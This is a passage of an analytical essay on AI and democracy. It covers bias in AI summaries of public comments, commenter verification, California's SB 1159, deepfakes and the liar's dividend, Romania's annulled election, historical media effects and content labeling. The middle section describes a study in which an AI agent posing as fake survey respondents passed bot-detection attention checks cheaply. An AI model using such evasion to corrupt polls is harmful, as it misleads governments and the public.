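AI summaries can introduce biases. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 public opinions and found that their summaries underrepresented minority positions and varied with the order of the opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models trained to summarise formal writing may misread or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups. An agency that relied on such tools could get through its backlog of comments but still hear mainly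 from the groups it already listened to.

Former federal officials warn that courts may also overturn rules that agencies made with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency that used AI to read comments faster could then spend years in litigation.

### Checking who is writing

An agency can check who sent a comment instead of judging the text. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. Planning consultants suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode, because heavier ones drive people away. Carers, shift workers and people with disabilities found it easier to take part when they could comment online, and they could be among the first to give up if the process becomes harder. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that agencies under pressure will go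 further, with complicated forms, faster handling for people who pay, or rules that let them ignore whole categories of mail.

California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 stating that an AI system is not a "person" entitled to request records or comment at public meetings (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters and requests, provided they send roughly as many as one person normally would.

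The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes two opponents, both civil liberties groups, who doubted that officials could enforce such rules fairly. The groups said officials would have no clear criteria for deciding who had used AI, and would have to question people who are legally entitled to comment under an alias. They also said an agency might ignore a troublesome requester by claiming they were a machine. They added that existing law already lets agencies push back against overly broad records requests.

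The ban on impersonation also has a gap, because it covers only impersonation that uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast campaign, which Cabaldon cited as a reason for writing the bill. It also would not cover someone who forged letters with a simple template. Other fraud laws may apply in such cases, but the harm to the agency is the same whichever software the forger used.

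### AI agents that answer surveys

A government that no longer trusts the comments and letters it receives might turn to opinion polls. Pollsters choose whom to ask, or at least weight the answers to match the makeup of the population, so an angry minority can't dominate the results by writing more often. However, many polls now recruit people online and pay them a small sum, so fraudsters and political operators can sign up too.

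In a 2025 study in PNAS, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered online surveys as a made-up person with a particular age, education and politics. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

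Those numbers are small because the race was close. If 1,000 people split evenly between two candidates, adding 30 fake supporters for one of them costs $1.50 and creates a lead of nearly three points. Turning a 70 per cent majority into a minority would take far more. But governments often use surveys on questions where opinion is nearly even, or to track changes of a few points in support for a policy.

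Westwood's study shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are already answering surveys. Operators who only want the payment might have their agents answer fairly randomly, which would add noise to the results without favouring either side. Someone with a political aim could do more damage with fewer responses. The threat is mainly to online panels that people can sign up for themselves. A survey that picks addresses at random and sends an interviewer to the door is much harder to infiltrate, but much more expensive.

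The same principle could protect public consultation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest panels of citizens chosen by lot, because an impostor can't volunteer for a place. They also suggest platforms where people vote on short statements instead of sending letters, which makes it harder to flood a consultation with text. The platforms would still need to confirm that each voter was a real person. A panel that met in person would largely avoid that problem, but it could include at most a few hundred people, while anyone can write a letter.

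## Whether knowing about fakes lowers trust in evidence and elections

A pollster who learns that some survey answers come from machines has to be more suspicious of the genuine ones. Citizens face the same problem with recordings, news reports and election results. Some researchers think this suspicion could do more harm than the deception, because a fake misleads only the people who see and believe it, while doubt can spread to all other evidence.

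### The liar's dividend

A deepfake is a realistic video, picture or sound recording made or altered with AI. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as a deepfake. Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019).

Suppose a recording seems to show a minister taking a bribe. A viewer who can't tell real recordings from fakes previously thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the minister was corrupt. A real recording would prove guilt, and a fake would be no evidence either way. If 1 per cent of such recordings are fake, the viewer should now be about 99 per cent sure of the minister's guilt (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1). If 30 per cent are fake, the figure is only 73 per cent. The recording multiplies the odds of guilt by about 990 in the first case and by only 24 in the second.

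A second recording from an unconnected source would multiply the odds by 24 again and raise the viewer's confidence above 98 per cent. Fakes therefore do the most damage to uncorroborated evidence, such as a villager's phone video of a soldier beating a prisoner.

Viewers judging whether a recording is real can only go by the share of recordings they believe are fake, which may be far from the true share. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, cite a 2024 survey in which 47 per cent of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content. If people overestimate the number of fakes, liars can more easily dismiss real recordings as fake, even when few fakes are circulating.

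People have already dismissed real photographs and videos as fake. In 2024 a claim went viral that Kamala Harris's campaign had faked photographs of an airport crowd, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). When the Princess of Wales announced in a video that year that she had cancer, some viewers called the video a deepfake (*Face Deepfakes*, 2025). *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

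A false claim of fakery can also be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a commander on trial for war crimes could delay the case and force expensive disputes between experts just by saying that someone had cloned his voice. This is a legal argument rather than a measurement, but the court would face the delay and expense whatever the judges believed.

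### Dismissing a real scandal as fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the tactic works on voters. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a report of a real politician's offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a response in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. The control group saw no response.

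When participants had read about the scandal in text, both versions raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

Calling a video a deepfake mostly failed to raise support for the politician. It worked in only one of the four tests with video, raising support by 0.14 standard deviations. That test took place just after the November 2022 elections, and the politician's denial blamed opponents. The partisan mood at the time may explain the result, or people may have learned more about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two video experiments. Convincing AI video has since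 become much easier to make, so these results may no longer show how well such denials work against video.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from fakes. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over the denial, which politicians could use long before AI, was small enough to be due to chance. In a further test, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

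The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. But only 23 to 33 per cent of people in the control groups trusted the media to begin with, and each participant saw just one or two false claims, so the experiments can't rule out that seeing such claims for years would lower trust.

### Warnings about deepfakes

Governments and journalists often warn people about deepfakes. In two survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that these warnings made people more likely to think that any video they watched was fake, including real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos. Similarly, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers in the United States and Britain believed headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them.

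Deepfakes can lower trust even among people who haven't been warned about them. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. But the researchers did not assign uncertainty at random, so people who already distrusted social media may have been more likely to feel unsure.

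Many people also judge whether something is fake by whose side it helps. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan's war, concludes that people judged them more by their politics than by signs of AI. If so, the label "deepfake" is a new reason for people to reject what they would have rejected anyway.

An experiment by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) with the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gives a more hopeful result. The newspaper showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. But they visited its website 2.5 per cent more often straight afterwards, and five months later about a third fewer of the subscribers among them had cancelled. They seem to have concluded that a source that checks its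 pictures had become more valuable. These people already read a serious newspaper, though, and someone who trusts no newspaper would have no such source to rely on.

### When more doubt makes people less accurate

Scepticism helps people only if they direct it mainly at false information. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled experiments in which about 194,000 participants from 40 countries judged whether news items were true. People could generally tell true news from false, but they made more mistakes by doubting true items than by believing false ones.

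This matters because most news that people see is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, five of them false, and misjudges a fifth of each kind. They reject 19 true stories and believe one false one. If a warning makes them ten percentage points less likely to believe any story, they will reject 28 or 29 true stories and believe half a false one on average. The warning therefore adds nine or ten mistakes and prevents half of one. At these error rates, doubting all stories equally improves accuracy only when more than half of them are false.

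Some mistakes are more harmful than others, and believing one forged accusation the day before a vote may do more damage than ignoring ten true reports about road repairs. The experiments Pfänder and Altay pooled also tended to contain far more false news than people normally see, which may have made participants unusually suspicious. Still, the calculation suggests that a public campaign should teach people which sources to trust, not just tell them that anything could be fake.

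People have good reason to doubt anonymous videos more than they used to, because such videos now prove less. This doubt becomes harmful when people extend it to evidence backed by several independent witnesses, or to a vote count that observers from every party have watched. Most of the experiments measured belief in single items, so they provide little evidence about how often people extend their doubt this far.

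### What people expect AI to do to institutions

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon. He is more worried about how governments, parties, platforms and news organisations use AI. Many people already expect AI to make these institutions worse, so careless use could reduce trust in them even when they mean well. People might also come to believe that politicians are rigging elections with AI when this is "not or barely happening".

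Surveys show that many people expect AI to be misused in elections. Of the 9,720 American adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in August and September 2024, 39 per cent said people would use AI mostly for bad in that year's presidential campaign, and 5 per cent said mostly for good. In Europe, 40 per cent of voters feared that AI would be misused during elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed six countries for the Reuters Institute in June and July 2025 and found that, on average, 12 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 per cent for news made entirely by humans.

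The surveys support Simon's premise but not yet his conclusion, because none of these questions measures whether AI has reduced people's trust. Someone can expect campaigns to misuse AI and still accept the election result, and a reader who is uncomfortable with machine-written news may turn to newspapers that avoid it.

Americans' trust in the news media was also low long before ChatGPT. Gallup has asked Americans for decades how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was 72 per cent in 1976 and 32 per cent in 2016. It was 34 per cent in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and 28 per cent in September 2025. Even if AI caused all of the fall since 2022, which nobody has shown, it would account for six of the 44 points lost since 1976.

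Simon argues that elected leaders who violate the rule of law threaten democracy far more than persuasive AI does. His argument about trust also suggests that warnings about AI may backfire. A government that constantly talks about manipulated elections may encourage people to believe that elections are manipulated, and Romania's government went much further than talking.

### Romania's annulled election

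On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 per cent of the vote. After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the outgoing president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

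The judges held that social media algorithms had promoted one candidate aggressively, that his supporters' posts lacked the labels the law requires on election advertising, and that he had declared no campaign spending even though his campaign was obviously expensive. They also referred to his use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". But neither the European Court's account of the ruling nor the summary in Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process* (2025) identifies any AI-generated message or gives the number of voters who saw one. TikTok's recommendation system is a kind of AI, but it selects videos rather than making them, so its part in the campaign wasn't AI persuasion as defined here.

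Investigators later strengthened the case for foreign interference. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election* describes a September 2025 report by the General Prosecutor's office. Prosecutors alleged that a Russian-linked operation used more than 2,000 Facebook pages, copies of trusted news sites, paid advertising and AI-generated content, first to build an audience and then to support Georgescu. AI was one of several tools, and the prosecutors did not show that the operation as a whole had changed the result.

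Some of the promotion of Georgescu may have come from inside Romania. North South Notes' *The Forest*, a newsletter, says later investigations found that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid a firm to recruit TikTok influencers who campaigned for him. Political scientists also attribute the result to inequality and anger at the established parties. The runner-up, Elena Lasconi, was also an anti-establishment candidate, and a campaign for Georgescu does not easily explain her success.

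The presidency still defends the ruling. In November 2026 it acknowledged that the court's evidence had been incomplete, but said that later checks had confirmed it (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). It added that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect, because a candidate polling at 3 per cent two weeks before the vote had finished with 23 per cent. That jump shows that something unusual happened, but not how much of it was due to hidden promotion, to voters who liked what they saw, or to polls that had missed his supporters.

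International bodies did not settle the question. The European Court rejected Georgescu's complaint because its convention guarantees free elections only for legislatures, and Romania's president is not part of one. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in its *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) that courts may annul elections only under strict conditions, but it declined to judge the Romanian case. According to Green European Journal, the commission's view is that irregularities must have affected the outcome for an annulment to be justified, which is especially hard to prove for online campaigning.

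Many Romanians never accepted the decision. In an IRES poll shortly afterwards, 62 per cent called it a bad one. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, was still condemning it two years later (Coșlea, 2026, *Elena Lasconi, atac la Nicușor Dan*). Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *Fost președinte CCR*). The far-right party AUR calls it a coup, and Georgescu has called later elections "a farce".

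Romania held a new election in May 2025, and the winner, Nicușor Dan, took office. In that sense its institutions coped with the annulment. But trust in the presidency continued to fall, from about 35 per cent in July 2025 to 28 per cent in January 2026 in INSCOP polls. Georgescu was the most trusted politician in the country in a January CURS poll, at 36 per cent. The fall in trust can't all be blamed on the annulment, because the government was also raising taxes and cutting spending in those months. No one can know how much trust Romania would have lost if the run-off had gone ahead and Georgescu had won with the help of a covert campaign.

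Dan had promised a full report on the annulment but suggested in November 2026 that there may not be a separate one, according to Elbers's *2024* (2026). That week he also said that the court had not based its decision on Russian interference, but clarified within hours that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) observes that, without convincing explanations based on clear evidence, each camp has found its own arguments.

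Better evidence might have persuaded some doubters, but it could hardly have arrived in time. The judges ruled two days after the intelligence notes became public. Dan has said proving Russian interference can take three to five years, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian president promises report on 2024 cancelled elections*.

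## What radio, television and the internet did to politics, and whether AI differs

It can take years to prove what one online campaign did and decades to measure the effect of a whole medium. Economists have now measured the effects of several older media, mostly with natural experiments, in which chance or geography exposed some people to a medium and not others. These studies can measure what laboratory experiments on AI can't, such as the effect of long exposure on real votes and, in one case, on mass violence.

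### Printing and the Reformation

Historians have long linked the printing press to the spread of Protestantism after 1517, when Martin Luther began publicly attacking Church practices. But printers tended to set up in rich, literate cities, which might have turned Protestant anyway. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin tried to separate the effect of the press from the effects of wealth and literacy. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press, so Rubin used a city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press by 1500. He estimated that having one made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

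The method is valid only if distance from Mainz affected religion solely through printing. That is debatable, because cities near Mainz also shared trade routes and rulers. And a city often became Protestant because its council or prince chose it, regardless of what most residents had read. Still, the estimate is far larger than any effect researchers have found for a modern election campaign.

### German radio before and after Hitler took power

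German radio is unusually informative because its political bias reversed. Until 1929 it carried almost no politics. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, then introduced pro-government political news and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the stations.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the position and power of transmitters to calculate radio signal strength in each locality. They compared changes in the Nazi vote in places with and without reception. Radio's effect on the vote reversed when the political slant of the broadcasts did, which a fixed difference between these places, such as wealth, could not easily explain.

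The Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and the researchers estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio. By that estimate, the broadcasts account for about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

Radio first slowed the Nazis and then helped them, but it didn't bring them to power. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, before his party had access to any station, and he gained control of radio through his control of the state. The Nazis also used violence and arrests in the March election campaign, and would have been by far the largest party even without the extra 2.9 points.

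The effect of later propaganda depended on the audience. Where antisemitism had deep roots, radio increased the number of antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and the number of Jews deported, mostly after neighbours had denounced them. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, radio reduced both. Adena and colleagues point out that if the broadcasts had only signalled that the regime would tolerate attacks on Jews, they shouldn't have reduced hostility anywhere. At least some of the effect therefore came from changing people's minds.

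### Rwanda's hate radio

Between half a million and a million people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM, whose founders belonged to the extremist movement behind the killing, called on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills block radio signals more or less at random, so *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with good and bad reception. It measured participation in the killing by the number of people the authorities later prosecuted.

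He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so the message mattered, not just the presence of radio.

The broadcasts also influenced many people who did not listen to them. They drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages where the station could be heard, and about 16,000 more in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. A study comparing only listeners with non-listeners would have missed most of this effect.

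These estimates have weaknesses, since a village with a good signal may have had few radios, and prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. Some of the effect wasn't persuasion in the usual sense, because the station correctly told listeners that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. On these figures, 90 per cent of the participation would have happened without RTLM, in a country that had been at war since 1990 and whose government organised the killing.

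Radio can also reduce prejudice between groups. A radio soap opera did so in a year-long field experiment in Rwanda after the genocide, cited in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022).

### Fox News in a settled democracy

American cable television is a better guide to how a partisan medium affects politics in a peaceful country where it has rivals. The conservative Fox News Channel started in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, so some towns had it by the 2000 election while similar towns nearby did not. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. Before the channel existed, voting trends in those towns had been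 no different from trends in the others.

Nationally, that was about 200,000 votes, or 0.15 to 0.2 points, because only about 35 per cent of households could get the channel. The effect was small but probably enough to decide the 2000 election, which came down to a few hundred votes in Florida. Shifts of this size are hard to detect, and an earlier draft of the study had found no effect.

The result seems to conflict with the field experiments in which months of campaign advertising had almost no effect. The difference may be that people chose to watch Fox News and kept returning to it. The researchers estimate that it persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because it depends on whether "viewer" means anyone who remembers watching in the past week or only someone who recorded at least half an hour in a diary. The effect hadn't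 shrunk by 2004, when the channel's slant was well known. It was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition limits a partisan source's influence.

An AI assistant is more like a channel of this kind than like an advertisement, because people seek it out. About 17 per cent of Americans had watched Fox News in the previous week. If 30 per cent regularly used an assistant that favoured one party, and it was as effective as Fox News, it would shift the national vote by roughly 0.3 points. That is smaller than the one-point shift in opinion calculated earlier for a one-sided assistant, though votes are also harder to change than opinions.

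### Mobile internet and confidence in government

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing and video. They combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of network coverage. Coverage might have expanded first in places where attitudes were already changing, so they also used the frequency of lightning strikes to predict where it would expand. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the building of networks, but have no obvious connection with politics. The results were the same with both methods.

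Over the decade, 39 per cent of people in an average region gained internet access. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. If the change came only from those who gained access, their confidence fell by about six points. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

Part of this distrust was deserved, although it may still have made countries harder to govern, since people who distrust a government may be less willing to accept its decisions. Confidence fell only where governments did not censor the internet and where there was at least some corruption. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it rose. Real corruption scandals also influenced opinion more in regions with 3G. In these cases the public became better at judging its government and less accepting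 of its authority, but a survey that measured only trust would have missed the improvement in judgement.

However, better information doesn't explain everything that happened in Europe. Across 102 elections, the spread of 3G in an average region lowered the governing party's vote by 4.7 points and raised the vote of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, although voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to them too. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed.

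### Switching social media off, and on

In 2020 Meta let academics run large experiments on its platforms. In one, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts. A randomly chosen 27 per cent received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one week.

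Leaving either platform had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. Political participation fell, mainly online. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news, but may also have believed less of the circulating misinformation. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports similar results for news knowledge from the 2022 French presidential election. Another of the Meta experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

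These are the sceptics' best results on social media, but they measure effects only on individuals. When one person leaves Facebook, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians stay and keep reacting to what happens there. The RTLM result shows how much an experiment on individuals can miss when influence spreads from one person to another. The volunteers were also unusual. Fewer than one in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample.

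In a later experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and others the opposite way. Users switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect.

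Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by suggesting that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If other platforms work this way, paying people to leave for six weeks can't show how the previous ten years of use affected them. The experiment on X found no effect on which party people identified with, though the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* notes that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to change.

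Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy. Most found that heavier users of digital media took part in politics more and tended to know more about it, but trusted institutions less and were more polarised. Only 24 could test whether digital media caused these differences, and most of those found the same pattern. Benefits appeared more often in emerging democracies, and harms in established ones. Few articles reported no effect, perhaps because researchers rarely publish such results. The review covers research only up to September 2021, before the Meta experiments were published.

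### When a medium had large effects

Radio, television and the internet usually had small average effects on politics where people had many sources of news and settled opinions, as in the United States. The effects were larger when one side controlled the main medium, as in Germany in 1933. They were most destructive when that side was also preparing violence, as in Rwanda, where most people had no source of news but radio. Mobile internet, by contrast, had sizeable effects because it ended a government's control over information.

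This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and economists tend to study media they already suspect mattered. But it fits the finding that propaganda worked best on people already inclined to believe it. It also means that, depending on the country, it is defensible to say either that earlier media had small effects or that they helped to destroy democracies.

### The argument from precedent

Sceptics often treat this history as a reason for calm. Their argument has three premises:

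1. Earlier media raised the same fears.
2. Societies adapted to those media.
3. AI is similar to them in the ways that matter.

They conclude that societies will probably adapt to AI too.

There is strong evidence that new media repeatedly provoke fear. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes an American paediatrician's warning in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Some, she wrote, consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, so parents had seen radio enter almost every home within the span of a childhood. Similar warnings followed about comic books, television, video games and smartphones.

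Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by promising to act but leave it to scientists to find answers. The scientists start from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on. Simon and Altay think the alarm about AI and elections is another turn of this cycle. They add that people are alarmed partly because they consistently believe others are easier to influence than they are themselves.

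But fears can fade without being disproved. In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio mainly because television arrived, not because research had found radio harmless. Her examples also mostly concern children's health and behaviour. Political fears have a more mixed record, since people who worried about what radio could do in the hands of the Nazis were right. So although the cycle shows that public alarm is poor evidence of danger, it doesn't rule danger out.

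### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best recent example of an exaggerated political fear. It had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most without their consent, and claimed it could target messages to voters' personalities. When the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that the firm had swung the American election and the Brexit referendum.

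Simon writes that critics dismissed the company's claims as marketing hype at the time, and that later research has largely debunked them. The British data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, that some of its staff had doubted those methods, and that it had not worked on the referendum beyond some early enquiries. Laboratory studies of AI also suggest that personal data add little to a message's effect.

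The misuse of data was real, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy. The mistake was to believe that a company could sway voters because it had their data and its salesman said it could. People make the same mistake when they accept a vendor's claims about AI campaigning without evidence. The comparison applies less to the experiments on AI persuasion, in which independent researchers measured the effect against control groups. Even so, it is a reason for caution about assuming that an effect measured in a survey would carry over to an election.

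### How earlier societies adapted

Sceptics can point to democracies that adapted to radio quickly and peacefully. In 1927, only a few years after broadcasting became popular, the US Radio Act required a station that gave airtime to one candidate to offer the same to the others. Britain put its radio under a public corporation the same year, and both democracies survived the 1930s.

Elsewhere adaptation took far longer or came by force. Europe's religious wars did not end until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, 131 years after Luther's protest. Printing was only one of their many causes, but that century is hard to describe as a successful adjustment. Germans got independent broadcasting only after the Allies had defeated and occupied the country, and then only in the west. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM stopped broadcasting when a rebel army won the war, and an international tribunal later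 convicted its founders.

Societies that survived earlier new media are also a biased sample. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five new media had a 10 per cent chance of bringing down any given democracy. About 59 per cent of democracies would survive all five (0.9 to the fifth power), and each survivor's own history would contain no failures. Someone who initially thought "new media are harmless" and "each carries a 10 per cent risk" equally likely should become only 63 per cent confident in harmlessness after seeing one randomly chosen democracy survive all five. If only survivors can be observed, their survival should not change that person's confidence.

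Sceptics can fairly reply that historians also study the democracies that failed. Radio reached Sweden and Britain as well as Germany, so the medium alone can't explain why German democracy fell. Economic depression, the legacy of a lost war and the choices of a few politicians seem to have mattered much more. This weakens the case for blaming radio, but it also suggests that strong democracies adapt and fragile ones may not, which is less reassuring than saying that societies adapt.

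It is also too early to say that societies have adapted to the internet. Guriev and colleagues found that the effect of 3G on confidence in government stayed about the same between 2008 and 2017.

### Whether AI is like earlier media

Orben argues that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people first think, but also that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects. The question is therefore whether the particular ways AI differs would change the outcome.

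**Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can respond to a person's doubts.** In laboratory studies, conversations with AI persuaded people more than text it had written, though much of its advantage over human debaters came from its speed. Sceptics can reply that this improves an old form of persuasion rather than creating a new kind of power. Canvassers have always been able to respond to doubts, and their visits rarely changed votes in general elections.

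**AI conversations are private.** Anyone could hear what RTLM was broadcasting, but people who want to rebut a chatbot may not know what it has told its users. Private persuasion isn't new, though. Guriev and colleagues describe how false stories spread widely through the messaging service WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election. Chatbots are in one respect easier to investigate than private messages, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times. This works less well if the chatbot's answers depend on information it has about the user.

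**AI makes individual attention cheap.** Replying separately to each person, or creating a crowd of different voices, used to be expensive. Low cost alone isn't new, since radio already cost very little per listener. Schroeder and colleagues also expect AI swarms to test huge numbers of message variants and spread the ones that work, as long as they get usable feedback. The number of people these messages reach would still limit their effect.

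**AI improves quickly.** This seems to be the most serious difference. Radios changed little between 1925 and 1940, which gave people time to adapt their laws and habits. GPT-4o became noticeably more persuasive in less than eight months. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to control before its harms are known, but that by the time they are known, everything else has been built around it and control is hard. With AI, researchers may also finish studying a system after everyone has stopped using it.

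Sceptics can answer that human psychology limits manipulation in ways that better models won't change. Simon and Altay cite research showing that new information usually changes people's views only slightly, and that people tend to trust their own judgement over others' even without good reason. They also argue that repetition is less powerful in politics than in the laboratory. When researchers repeated false statements by Trump, Republicans came to believe them more but Democrats believed them less. Defences can also improve, because the same models can check claims and look for coordinated accounts.

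AI is also several media at once, so the right precedent depends on how it is used. Several competing assistants, some with a slant, would resemble American cable television, whose effects were small but occasionally enough to decide an election. A state that controlled the only assistant its citizens could use would be closer to Germany after January 1933.

### Labels and proof of origin

Many proposals for adapting to AI begin with labeling AI-generated content. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, telling some that an expert AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on average. Almost everyone believed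 the label, but it had no detectable effect on how much their opinions changed or how accurate they thought the message was.

This appears to contradict Altay and Gilardi's finding that an AI label makes people believe headlines less, but both results can be right. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message whoever wrote it, but they have to take a headline on trust. Labels may therefore affect belief in reports and pictures more than belief in arguments. The label in the PNAS Nexus study also described the AI as an expert, and a less flattering label might have a different effect. Either way, labels can't do much about chatbots, whose users already know they are talking to a machine, or about covert operators, who won't label their own posts.

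Proof of origin takes the opposite approach and marks what is genuine. A camera or a newspaper attaches a digital signature to a picture, and software can check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The signature can't show that a picture is fair or that its caption is true. People can also infer little from a missing signature until nearly everyone uses them.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the videos people see are fake, and that fakes never carry a valid signature. If a fifth of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video has about a 6 per cent chance of being fake, barely above the original 5 per cent. If 95 per cent are signed, the chance rises to 51 per cent. The system would then be useful, but nearly half of the unsigned videos would still be real, and many might come from people with old phones or witnesses afraid to be identified.

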